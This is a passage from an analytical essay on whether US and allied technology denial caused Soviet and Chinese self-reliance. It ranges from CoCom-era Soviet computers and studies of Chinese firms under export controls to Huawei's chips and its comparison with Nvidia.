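| First computer to store its own program | 1949 | 1951 | 2 years |
| First large transistorised computer (M-220 for the Soviet Union) | 1958 | 1964 | 6 years |
| IBM's System/360 and the first ES machines | 1965 | 1972 | 7 years |
| IBM's System/370 and the second ES generation | 1970–71 | 1979 | 8 to 9 years |

Most of the gap had opened before the ES series existed, so copying IBM can't have caused it. Copying didn't close it either, since the engineers needed time to study each new IBM machine and prepare a factory to make their version. The CIA put the Soviet bloc about seven years behind in the mid-1970s and forecast that the lag would grow to around fifteen years in the late 1980s, when the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s.

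By then the bloc was locked into IBM's architecture, although it had bought hardly anything. Its programs and training were all based on that architecture, so its next computers had to follow IBM's next ones. IBM was also moving more of its system software into microcode, which outsiders could not easily read. The CIA thought this would push the Soviet Union towards spying on IBM itself.

But imitation can end differently. The American company RCA built machines on IBM's architecture before the Soviet bloc did, and Goodman considers the Japanese the most successful imitators. They copied the same family of computers and became serious competitors. Unlike the Soviet Union, Japan had customers who could buy elsewhere and open access to Western suppliers.

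Japan is therefore evidence against imitation as the main cause, but it can't separate the effects of the embargo from those of central planning, because it had neither. Software helps more to distinguish them. The embargo hardly restricted IBM's programs, and Soviet specialists could buy them, read about them or discuss them with foreign colleagues. They still took as long as IBM had, and were slow to use what they got. Maintenance also helps distinguish the two. Goodman quotes a Soviet newspaper article about an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that had kept an ES-1020 for three years in a room without air conditioning, which no foreign government had embargoed. The computer overheated, and the institute's machines worked three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen.

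Goodman attributes such stories to the incentives Soviet managers faced. The plan set targets for how many processors a computer factory should make and, somewhat less urgently, how many printers and disk drives. Factories got little credit for installing or repairing machines. A manager who improved the product risked missing that year's target, and one who beat the target could expect a higher one the next year. Customers could not switch suppliers. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year in the Soviet Union.

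The embargo explanation is strongest for components. Soviet factories could not make enough good integrated circuits, and CoCom had blocked the purchase of plants that would have made more. In 1973 the CIA expected the speed at which the bloc could mass-produce its computers to depend critically on further Western help. East Germany also fits this explanation. It had central planning and was under the same embargo, but its engineers had better access to Western technology, particularly through West Germany, and they built the best of the first ES machines. The CIA judged the workmanship on one of their circuit boards close to Western standards. However, East Germany already had more industrial experience, so better access does not fully explain its results.

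Levin and colleagues test the embargo another way. The United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, and the gap did not close in between. They conclude that Soviet organisation mattered more than American policy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because détente never opened up sales of chip factories or the largest computers, and a new factory would take most of a decade to benefit computer users. In *Minding the Gap*, a thesis on the 1960s, Cappiello (2010) argues from the history of computer exports that Soviet technology policy responded to changes in Western controls.

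The Soviet government caused some of the isolation itself by restricting travel by its own specialists, which Goodman thinks prevented much of the learning that comes from meeting people. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* makes a similar point about trade, describing the Iron Curtain as a kind of export control. When a country lets few of its engineers go abroad, an embargo against it looks more effective than it is.

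Planning therefore seems the best explanation for the lag in software and in the use of computers, while the embargo probably did real damage to chip production. Nobody can divide the lag neatly between the two, because each worsened the other's effects. Factories with poor methods needed foreign equipment more, and factories that could not buy it had fewer chances to learn better methods.

### From Moscow to Beijing

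Levin and colleagues recommend that the United States keep a short, up-to-date list of controlled technologies and enforce it with allies. They think broad bans would add little, because how well a country innovates depends more on its own institutions than on what others refuse to sell it. They also think China uses foreign technology better than the Soviet Union did, but has some of the same organisational problems.

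*Hard Then, Harder Now* puts more weight on the difference between China and the Soviet Union. It describes Chinese companies as successfully absorbing restricted technologies and innovating with them, and it predicts that controls on China will weaken over time, as CoCom's did. A Chinese chip designer also has demanding customers and rivals, which the Minsk plant lacked.

If that is right, the Soviet case is a poor guide to how much either policy can achieve with China. The Soviet Union absorbed Western technology poorly, so it gained less from buying it and lost less when CoCom blocked a sale. A buyer that absorbs technology well gains more from each sale and loses more from each refusal, but it is also more likely to find a substitute.

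## Whether denial causes self-reliance or self-reliance was coming anyway

Nobody can say what the Soviet computer industry would have done under open trade, and the same problem arises with China. The claim that denial made China more self-reliant compares what happened with what would have happened under open sales. Looking at China before and after a control doesn't help much, because almost everything in Chinese technology was growing. *Technological Decoupling?*, a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024), reports that Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patents a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022. Almost any group of Chinese companies would have more patents after an American control than before it, even if the control had done nothing.

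Comparing restricted technologies with unrestricted ones has a different flaw, because Washington chooses what to restrict. If it picks fields in which China is already spending heavily, those fields will probably grow faster with or without a control. If it picks technologies that are hardest to copy, such as lithography, they will grow more slowly. A fair test would compare restricted products with ones that Washington nearly restricted.

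### The products dropped from the 2007 rule

Liu and colleagues found such a test in the 2007 American rule on sales that might help the Chinese military. The July 2006 draft covered 77 groups of products with both civilian and military uses. After companies objected, BIS reviewed how useful each group was to a military, how much of it American companies exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. It then dropped 18 groups and restricted the other 59. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the restricted products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

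The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the affected group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that affected firms went from 10 patents a year to 19 while comparison firms went from 10 to 15. The estimated effect of the rule would be 4 of the 9 additional patents, assuming the affected firms would have gained the other 5 without it. That assumption is easier to accept here than in most such studies, because research and patenting had followed similar trends in the two groups before 2007.

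The rule cut the value of restricted goods that affected firms imported from the United States by 89.5% relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The affected firms' spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1%, and their patent applications by 41.3%. These increases appeared within a couple of years and lasted through 2013, when the data end.

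These percentages make the effect look larger than it was, because most of the firms did little research to begin with. Before the rule, about 32% of them reported any R&D in a given year and 12% applied for a patent. The rule raised those shares by 3.6 and 2.8 percentage points, so the great majority of affected firms did not start research or patenting because of it.

The study's most striking figure is for Chinese companies that made the restricted products and sold them to affected firms, whose patent applications related to those products rose by 361%. But that was an increase of about 0.07 applications per company per year, from an average of about 0.02, or roughly 90 extra applications a year across all 1,321 suppliers. Because the starting average is rounded, it could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025, which would put the increase between about 290% and 480%.

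Another problem with the supplier result is that Liu and colleagues identified suppliers from tax invoices, which were available only from 2014, and assumed that the same companies had been suppliers all along. A company that responded to the rule by developing a restricted product and winning customers for it would appear in the 2014 invoices, but one that tried and failed would not. This probably makes the suppliers' response look stronger than it was.

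The results for importers are more robust, though to varying degrees. When Liu and colleagues matched affected firms more closely with similar firms, the rise in patents remained statistically significant, but the rise in R&D spending did not. Patents related to the restricted products increased significantly in every version of the test.

Beijing may also have caused part of the effect. In 2006, a year before the rule, China adopted a science plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. The largest category of restricted products was electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, while the dropped products were mostly other machinery and optical or surgical instruments. If the plan directed more research towards electronics, some of that research would appear in the comparison as an effect of the American rule. Private firms accounted for most of the increase, which counts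 somewhat against this explanation, but the sample had too few state-owned firms for a good comparison.

### Patents and capability

A patent application shows that someone thought an idea was worth protecting. Granted patents also rose, which suggests that the firms were not simply copying foreign inventions, since Chinese law bars patents on technology already public anywhere in the world. But an engineer can patent a better etching chamber without having a factory that can build it or a customer willing to risk a production line on it. Chinese lithography companies could likewise hold thousands of patents without shipping a machine as good as ASML's.

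Most of the importers' extra patents were not about the restricted products. A company that loses a component may redesign its product to use a different one, improve another part of the product, or move into a new line of business, and any of these can produce patents without producing a domestic version of the missing component. The firms' sales also fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group.

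Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity. Their study is the best evidence that denial makes companies try harder, but it doesn't show how often they succeed.

### Firms that shrink and invent more

Controls aimed at particular companies seem to do much more damage. Albertson and colleagues found that being on the Entity List cuts a Chinese firm's total assets by 36%, besides the average falls of 58% in revenue and 33% in staff mentioned earlier. The loss of revenue grows from 35% after one year to 82% after five.

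The five-year figure depends on firms that BIS listed before 2020, and the whole study uses a small sample. Of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list, only 149 had published enough financial data, including at least three years of it after the listing. Firms that collapsed quickly are therefore missing, which would make the average damage look too small. But Albertson and colleagues could not see whether listed firms moved business into new companies with different names, and any revenue moved this way would look like lost revenue.

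A firm can lose more than half its sales and still do more research. Suppose a company has sales of 1,000 and spends 50 on R&D. After a listing, its sales fall to 420, and it raises R&D to 60 to replace the American parts it can no longer buy. Albertson and colleagues found that listed firms cut staff more slowly than their sales fell, as one would expect if they were keeping their engineers while they looked for substitutes. The value of the firms' intangible assets, which include patents and licences, fell at first but began to recover in the fourth and fifth years. Albertson and colleagues suspect that new patents explain the recovery.

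In this example, R&D intensity, a common measure that divides research spending by sales, rises from 5% to about 14%. It would have risen to 12% even if the company had left its research budget at 50, because sales fell. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies in which Entity Listing raised patenting, innovation or R&D intensity, but a rise in intensity alone is weak evidence of new effort in a firm that is losing customers.

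*Technology Sanctions and Firm R&D* (2026), by contrast, compared listed Chinese firms with similar unlisted ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no significant rise in R&D spending or R&D intensity. Firms under the stricter licensing policy did receive more financial support from the Chinese government. So the state may have replaced some of their lost income without getting more research in return, at least by 2022.

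Cao and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Liu and colleagues. They matched 182 listed firms with similar Chinese firms and concluded that listing reduced the number and quality of their patents. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms that already held many patents lost less.

The two results can be reconciled because the firms lost different things. The 2007 rule took certain goods away from thousands of mostly private companies, few of which had special ties to American researchers. A listing singles out one company, and its American partners may stop working with it altogether. Replacing a missing component is a well-defined engineering problem, but it is harder to solve without the help of experienced colleagues.

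The studies' findings on suppliers do agree. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patenting in the fields that supply technology to the listed firms' fields, and a fall in the fields that use it. Crosignani and colleagues observed new Chinese suppliers at listed firms. Denial therefore seems to help the Chinese companies that make the missing product and to hurt many of those that need it. Opponents of denial mean roughly this when they say it gives customers to Huawei, although none of these studies shows how good the new suppliers' products became.

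### Rare earths: inventing a way to use less

China has also restricted exports itself. It controls about 60% of the mining and 90% of the processing of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and catalysts. In 2010, after a territorial dispute with Japan, it tightened its limits on exporting them. Cao reported in *Making rare earths rarer* that Beijing had cut the quota for the second half of that year by 70%. Prices outside China rose between tenfold and forty-five-fold and stayed high for about five years, until Beijing relaxed the limits after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

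*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each manufacturing industry needed rare earths and how easily it could replace them. Outside China, the industries most exposed to the shortage produced many more patents for using less of these metals or doing without them. Toyota and Honda were among the companies that announced such efforts as early as 2010. Exports from the exposed industries also grew faster, with an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average gaining about 0.35 percentage points a year in export growth. Exposed industries inside China, which could still get plenty of rare earths, had no such gain.

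China's restrictions thus helped the foreign manufacturers they should have hurt. In Alfaro and colleagues' model of this effect, the result depends on users having no easy substitute for the input, which makes a shortage very expensive and an invention that saves even a little of the input very valuable. AI chips fit this description fairly well, and *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a similar response in Chinese models that need less compute.

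But using less of a product is different from being able to make it. Fifteen years after the first restrictions, China still dominated the mining and processing of rare earths, and it restricted exports again in April 2025 in response to American tariffs. Foreign manufacturers had become more efficient, and their governments knew that the supply was unreliable, but they still depended on China. The episode is good evidence that denial encourages invention, but it also shows that invention does not necessarily lead to self-reliance.

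### French cotton behind the blockade

*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) studies a case in which new factories did appear. During the Napoleonic Wars, the French navy was too weak to blockade Britain, so Napoleon tried to close continental Europe's ports to British goods. He was much more successful in the north than in the south. British exports to northern Europe fell to a fifth of their peak, while shipments through southern Europe tripled. British yarn had to take a much longer route to northern France, but its route to southern France hardly changed.

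Juhász could therefore compare regions of the same empire that had received different amounts of protection for reasons unrelated to their cotton industries. According to her working paper, Juhász (2014), machine-spun yarn cost twice as much in France as in Britain at the start of the wars, although French spinners knew about the machines. The better-protected regions then built much more spinning capacity. The predicted capacity of a heavily protected region exceeded that of a lightly protected one by about as much as the average region had at the end of the blockade. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which faced less British competition, showed no similar pattern.

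The effect also lasted. Regions that had more spinning capacity in 1812 had more productive firms about thirty years later, and French exports of cotton goods grew after the war, although tariffs still partly protected the industry. In 1850, France and Belgium, which had both been in Napoleon's empire, had larger cotton-spinning industries than continental countries that the blockade had not protected. Juhász concludes that the new technology was "far from inevitable" in France. In the published version, she adds that the regions with more spinning had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not afterwards.

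This is the best historical evidence against the idea that self-reliance always comes anyway, but the embargo was only partial. The blockade kept out a finished product, British yarn, while French spinners kept the machines they knew how to use and bought raw cotton from countries other than Britain. The closest modern equivalent would be if China could not buy Nvidia's chips but could still buy the tools to make its own. Denying China those tools as well would be like taking away the French spinners' machines.

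Napoleon imposed the blockade, not the British government. Beijing can likewise shut out foreign chips whenever it wants, and its rules about buying Chinese products already partly do so. American denial gives Chinese chipmakers additional protection only to the extent that Beijing would otherwise have allowed more imports.

Juhász warned against applying her findings too freely when she spoke to the American Economic Association. She said international companies now move technology and people around the world far more easily, so a country may catch up without protection. She also said that such arguments "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". China is still behind the frontier in advanced chips, so the second warning doesn't rule out applying her findings there.

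### China's plans and the dates of the controls

If Beijing decided to build its own chip industry before the American controls began, the controls can't have caused that decision. The table compares the main Chinese plans with the main American restrictions. The three chip funds are those ITIF counted, and most of the other dates come from Gregory Allen's study for CSIS.

| Date | Chinese plan or fund | American restriction |
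|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Science plan calls for self-sufficiency in chips | |
| 2007 | | Rule on goods for the Chinese military |
| 2014 | National chip plan and first chip fund, 139 billion yuan | |
| 2015 | Roadmap sets targets for Chinese chipmaking tools | |
| April 2018 | | Ban on selling American chips to ZTE, a telecoms company |
| 2019 | Second chip fund, 204 billion yuan | Huawei added to the Entity List |
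| October 2022 | | Controls on AI chips and advanced chipmaking tools |
| 2024 | Third chip fund, 344 billion yuan | |

The 2015 roadmap called for China to get half of its tools for making 90- to 32-nanometre chips, and half of its 90-nanometre lithography machines, from Chinese companies by 2020. For the more advanced 20- to 14-nanometre tools, the target was 30% by 2025. Beijing was already paying for this, and the first chip fund bought a stake in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015. The roadmap and the investment came at least two years before the ZTE ban, which Allen treats as the start of the modern controls.

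Allen concludes that no American policy could now persuade China to stop pursuing self-reliance. He argues that if Washington offered to sell it nuclear submarines, China would buy as many as it could, copy them, and keep paying its own shipyards, because it would never expect the sales to last. The comparison is persuasive about the Chinese government but less so about Chinese companies. Businesses don't buy nuclear submarines, but thousands of companies choose between American and Chinese chips, and many prefer the American ones.

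China did not have open access to American technology at any point in this period, so its plans of 2006 and 2014 may have been partly a response to earlier, milder denial. CoCom restricted sales to China until 1994, and by 2002 an American government review openly described the policy of selling it only older chipmaking tools. The early dates of the plans therefore show that Beijing wanted self-reliance before the modern controls, but not that it would have wanted it as much under completely open trade.

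### Spending before and after 2018 and 2022

China's second chip fund, which followed the ZTE ban, was 47% larger than the first, and the third, which followed the 2022 controls, was 69% larger than the second. Only one of the three funds came before 2018, so there is no earlier trend to show whether growth sped up after the denials. China's economy and chip industry had also grown, and that alone might have led the government to enlarge the funds.

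Data on company spending cover a longer period. Allen measured research spending at the eight largest Chinese toolmakers with public accounts and found that its rapid growth began in 2015. Percentage growth has slowed since 2021, though the annual increases are still large. If the 2022 controls had set off a boom in Chinese toolmaking, one would expect growth to have sped up afterward.

Allen suggests two reasons why it didn't. One is that the 2022 controls took away foreign parts and advice when the toolmakers were already spending about as much as they could use well. The other is that stockpiles of foreign machines may have reduced demand for domestic ones for a while. The data fit both explanations, but they leave out Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be among the biggest spenders.

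The 2022 controls did not cut off China's overall supply of foreign chipmaking tools. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), tracks monthly trade from 2017 to August 2024. American controls reduced American chip exports to China by 21% but had no significant effect on American exports of chipmaking equipment. Other countries' exports of that equipment to China rose by 66.2%, with the largest gains in the European Union and Japan. Chinese chip production also grew, which Bonnet and colleagues attribute mainly to industrial policies Beijing had planned long before. Because China was expanding its factories with more foreign machinery than before, that growth is little evidence of what it could do without any.

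What Chinese leaders and companies did after the ZTE ban is better evidence of change. Xi Jinping used the episode to justify a push for self-reliance, and the central government told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote chips. Pony Ma, chairman of the technology company Tencent, said that "without microchips and operating systems, we can't compete competently". The following year, the memory-chip maker YMTC began its campaign to replace American suppliers. A separate study, CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, describes the controls as "inadvertently catalyzing" a more unified and urgent effort. Allen's objection still applies, since none of this shows that greater urgency brought self-reliance sooner.

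The 2015 targets provide a rough check, since Beijing set them before the modern controls. Allen cites a September 2024 review by the research firm Bernstein, which expected China to beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but possibly miss those for equipment and materials. The roadmap's target for a domestic immersion machine was before 2025, but the machine reportedly went into production only in 2026. Targets are partly wishes, so missing one doesn't prove that the controls caused a delay. Still, even if denial greatly accelerated Chinese toolmaking, it didn't do so enough to meet the timetable Beijing had set before the controls.

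### The science behind Chinese patents

Another sign that self-reliance was coming anyway would be a steady improvement in Chinese research that began long before the controls. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, looked for such an improvement in the 6.7 million invention patents that originated in China. They translated the patents' titles and summaries into English, picked out scientific phrases, and searched for the same phrases in earlier research papers. They split the credit for each phrase among the countries whose scientists had written those papers. If a phrase appeared in two Chinese papers, one American and one German, China got half the credit and the United States and Germany a quarter each.

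By this measure, Chinese papers supplied 1% of the science behind Chinese patents in 2000 and 26% in 2025. The American share fell from 32% to 17%, and China moved ahead in 2021. The result was similar for papers in leading journals, and the 2025 patents of Huawei and 13 other leading Chinese organisations also drew more on Chinese papers than on American ones. On the same measure, China had passed the United States in semiconductors and AI by 2025, but the United States was still slightly ahead in biotechnology, quantum technology and high-performance computing.

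These figures measure where scientists publish about an idea, which may not be where an inventor learned it. If Chinese scientists wrote four more papers using the phrase in the example above, China's share of the credit would rise from a half to three-quarters, even if every Chinese inventor first learned of the idea from the American paper. China became the world's largest producer of scientific papers during this period, so its share would have risen a good deal even if its inventors had not changed how they worked.

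Chen and Esposito therefore also traced each phrase to the country that used it first. For phrases more than ten years old, American scientists originated 41% and Chinese scientists 3%, and those shares have hardly changed. For newer phrases, China's share rose from 7% in 2000 to 46% in 2025, while the American share fell from 21% to 12%. Most phrases in Chinese patents are old, so Chinese inventors still build mainly on old foreign ideas that no government can now withhold.

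China overtook the United States as the source of the newer phrases in 2017, the year before the ZTE ban, so an important part of its ability to invent had caught up before the modern controls could have had any effect. Even after the controls began, the two countries continued to exchange ideas in most fields. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found no significant overall effect of the dispute on patent applications between the two countries from 2015 to 2020, though some fields suffered badly.

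Making a product takes more than research. A Chinese company could base a patent for a lithography lens entirely on Chinese papers and still be unable to polish the lens. Chen and Esposito argue that restricting China's access to American science is becoming less effective. Their data do not support the same conclusion about machines and components, which a buyer cannot get from published research.

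### Solar cells, electric cars and the limits of the comparison

Solar power, Allen's main example, is the clearest case of China becoming self-reliant without being denied technology. China now dominates the production of both solar cells and the equipment used to make them. The comparison with chips is unusually close because the two industries use similar machines, and Naura is a leading Chinese maker of machines for both.

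Foreign electric car companies even helped to train their Chinese competitors. Tesla began a major push to manufacture in China in late 2018 and built up local suppliers, which by 2024 provided more than 95% of the parts for its Shanghai factory. Those suppliers now also serve Tesla's Chinese rivals, and most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly work for those rivals.

Both cases count heavily against the claim that a rival that can buy good foreign products won't bother to build its own. They also show that selling equipment and training people can make a home industry cheaper to start. Supporters of chip sales could answer that nobody was trying to keep China dependent in these industries, and that a buyer learns less from a finished chip than from a factory. That is a fair defense of selling chips, but it doesn't support selling the tools to make them.

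Open sales ended in Chinese dominance in solar cells, but they do not always end that way. People remember the industries in which China succeeded. SMEE has done badly even in simple lithography machines, which China could still buy abroad. French spinners had known about the British machines for years before the blockade but had used few of them. Trade was open in all these cases and the results were very different, so the difficulty of the technology and the strength of foreign competition must explain much of what happened.

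### What is left for denial to explain

Denial probably changed the behaviour of private companies, but it did not give Beijing the goal of self-reliance or create China's research base. The 2007 evidence fits Arad and Hillman's point that private firms do not prepare for an embargo on their own, since private importers increased their research after they had lost their supplies. Similarly, Chinese chip factories had little interest in Naura's tools until they could no longer be sure of getting American ones. Beijing had been asking for such a change since 2006 without much success.

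Denial brings self-reliance closer only if it speeds companies up more than the loss of foreign parts and advice slows them down. As an invented example, suppose China would need twelve years of open trade to master a technology, and denial makes its companies work 20% faster. If that loss slows their progress by 5%, they will finish in about ten and a half years, but if it slows them by 30%, they will need more than fourteen. Companies that have lost a replaceable component are probably closer to the first case, and those trying to build an advanced lithography machine are probably closer to the second, because so many of its parts come from a few foreign specialists.

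## Huawei since 2019: whether effort closed the gap

Huawei, which makes telecoms networks and phones as well as AI chips, has lost access to some technology it could replace and some it could not. It had more money and engineers to respond with than almost any other Chinese company. That makes it a good test of whether more effort produces equal technology, but a poor guide to what happens to ordinary firms.

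### What Huawei bought and what it lost

In 2018 Huawei spent about $70 billion on components, around $11 billion of it with American companies such as Qualcomm, Intel and Micron. It already designed its own main phone processors, called Kirin, and that October it announced an AI chip, the Ascend 910. But it had no factory that could make these chips, so it relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker. Huawei provided about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. Huawei therefore depended on foreigners more for manufacturing than for design.

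BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. The listing did less damage at first than many expected, because American suppliers found they could legally ship many parts made outside the United States. TSMC also kept making Huawei's chips, and Huawei used the time to stockpile.

The loss of Google hurt Huawei sooner. Android's core is open-source, so Huawei could keep using it, but its new phones came without Google's app store, maps or YouTube. Buyers in Europe noticed, but Chinese buyers hardly did, because China already blocked those services.

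The 2020 rules were much more severe. In May BIS barred factories that used American equipment from making chips Huawei had designed, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September. In August BIS extended the ban to chips designed by others, which kept Huawei from buying phone processors from another Asian company instead. Washington later let Qualcomm sell Huawei chips for 4G phones but not 5G ones. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its budget phone brand, so that Honor could buy parts again.

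### Eight years of accounts

The revenue and research figures below come from Huawei's accounts. The phone figures from 2020 onwards are market researchers' estimates. They exclude Honor from 2021 and cover only China from 2023.

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | R&D (billion yuan) | R&D as share of revenue | Phones shipped (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | 102 | 14% | 206 |
| 2019 | 859 | 132 | 15% | 240 |
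| 2020 | 891 | 142 | 16% | 189 |
| 2021 | 637 | 143 | 22% | about 35 |
| 2022 | 642 | 162 | 25% | about 30 |
| 2023 | 704 | 165 | 23% | about 34 |
| 2024 | 862 | 180 | 21% | about 48 |
| 2025 | about 880 | about 190 | about 22% | about 47 |

Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, partly because it sold Honor, and did not return to roughly its 2020 level until 2025. Its phone shipments are still about a fifth of their 2019 level.

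Huawei was already raising its research spending quickly before the controls cut it off from suppliers, by about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018. Growth then slowed to about 9% a year from 2018 to 2025. Research spending rose from 16% to 22% of revenue in 2021, but almost entirely because revenue fell. Huawei spent only about 1 billion yuan more on research than the year before.

The purpose of Huawei's spending changed. Ren Zhengfei, its founder, said in early 2023 that the company had replaced 13,000 parts with Chinese ones in three years and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards. Much of this work recreated products Huawei already had. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Ren told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies working to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across the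 whole chip supply chain by 2028.

### HarmonyOS

In June 2021 Huawei began putting HarmonyOS, its replacement for Google's Android operating system, on phones. The early versions still ran Android apps, so app makers did not have to do anything. The version Huawei released in October 2024 does not run them, so developers have to write separate apps for it. Huawei said at the time that more than 15,000 apps and services were ready, while Google's and Apple's stores each offer well over a million apps.

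That was enough for many people in China, where a few large apps handle most messaging, payments and shopping. HarmonyOS overtook Apple's iOS there in early 2024, with about 17% of phone sales. It has gained few users abroad, where customers still want Google's services.

HarmonyOS is good evidence that a large company can escape software lock-in when it is forced to and has a big home market. Huawei would probably not have asked Chinese developers to rewrite their apps if it could have kept Google's services for its foreign customers.

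### The phone chip of 2023

In August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a new processor, the Kirin 9000S. The research firm TechInsights took one apart and found that SMIC had made the chip in China with a 7-nanometre process, without EUV lithography. The phone brought back the 5G speeds that Huawei's phones had lost, and many people in Washington took it as proof that the controls had failed.

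But TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometre chips since 2018, and Huawei's own 2020 phone chip used TSMC's better 5-nanometre process. After three years of work, Huawei had a domestic chip made with an older process than the one it had lost access to. A few weeks later, Apple released a phone with a 3-nanometre chip.

SMIC has since moved to a process called N+3. The research group Epoch AI puts its density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of AI chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage through 2030.

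A phone chip is also easier to make than an AI chip because it is smaller. Defects fall roughly at random across a wafer, so the share of good dies (the individual pieces of silicon) falls exponentially as die size increases. In Epoch AI's illustration, a factory that gets 70% good dies at 137 square millimetres, the size of a recent Kirin, would get only 12% at 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of Nvidia's largest dies.

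### Ascend against Nvidia

Huawei's current AI chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processing dies but different memory. The 950PR has slower memory and suits the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the prompt. The 950DT has faster memory and is the closer match for Nvidia's B300, the top chip of the Blackwell generation, which Nvidia is now replacing with Rubin.

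| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing speed (4-bit arithmetic) | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second |
| Manufacturing process | SMIC N+3, 7-nanometre class | TSMC, 4-nanometre class |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and memory bandwidth is how fast data can move between the memory and the processor. Nvidia's chip calculates almost seven times as fast as Huawei's 950DT but moves data only twice as fast. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia's chip provides about 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can write out an answer. Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set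 to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), so the chip may no longer match Nvidia's even on bandwidth per dollar.

The 950DT has about half the processing speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and similar memory bandwidth.

The gap was narrowing until recently. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that the best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese ones in 2018, but that Nvidia's B200 was only three times as fast as Huawei's previous chip, the 910C. Huawei's 950 is slower than the 910C in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 0.55 petaflops compared with about 0.78.

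The likely reason is that TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, while Huawei relies much more on SMIC for the 950. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 has two of about 400. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip illustration, about 18% of the larger dies would work, compared with about 35% of the smaller ones. Huawei seems to have accepted slower chips to get more of them.

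Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in processing speed to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. It appears to be comparing Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950, but Huawei has since brought its next chip forward. The training version of the Ascend 960 is now due three quarters early (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), in the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne, 2026, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*). If it arrives then with twice the 950's speed, as planned, the gap will be closer to nine times, which would still be wider than today's.

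### Joining many weaker chips

Huawei's main response to the gap is to connect more chips. In 2025 Eric Xu, then its rotating chairman, said the company would meet demand with large linked systems built using the manufacturing processes "practically available" to mainland China, Verdict reported.

A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among many. The chips exchange results after each step, and any chip waiting for data sits idle. Linking weak chips therefore works only if the connections are fast. Huawei, with its long experience in telecoms networks, is good at building such connections. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of the 910C chips with optical links that let any chip reach any other at full speed.

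Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, joins 72 chips. In 16-bit arithmetic, Huawei's system reaches about 300 petaflops and Nvidia's about 180, so Huawei gets 1.7 times the speed from 5.3 times as many chips. Huawei's system draws 3.9 times as much power, according to TweakTown's *Huawei unveils next-gen Ascend 920 AI chip*, so it uses about 2.3 times as much electricity for each calculation.

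China can probably afford this better than most countries because it has plenty of cheap electricity, but space and cooling add to the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei’s Ascend and Kunpeng progress* says Huawei needs about ten times as much floor space, power delivery and cooling as Nvidia for comparable low-precision work.

Larger systems also lose some of the benefit. Huawei's newer design connects up to 8,192 950DT chips, and Epoch AI explains that a system this large cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection. The full system has eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Messages between distant chips share links that can become congested, so programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Some models suit this arrangement well, but Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well it works in general.

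Joining chips also does nothing about a shortage of them. One full-size system uses as many chips as 21 of the CloudMatrix systems.

### How many Ascends

Bresnick writes that Huawei will reportedly produce only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and that these will provide less than 1% of the computing capacity that its American competitors will produce. The two figures seem to come from different sources.

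The 750,000 matches a Reuters report from March 2026. According to The Standard's *Huawei’s new AI chip find favour with ByteDance, Alibaba*, which carried it, two people with knowledge of the plans said Huawei intended to ship about that many 950PRs during the year. So the figure is a sales plan for one model. Epoch AI starts from the same 750,000 and adds 430,000 of the older 910C and 320,000 of the 950DT, for a total of 1.5 million Ascends. (An unrelated estimate of 750,000 for the 910C had circulated in 2025.)

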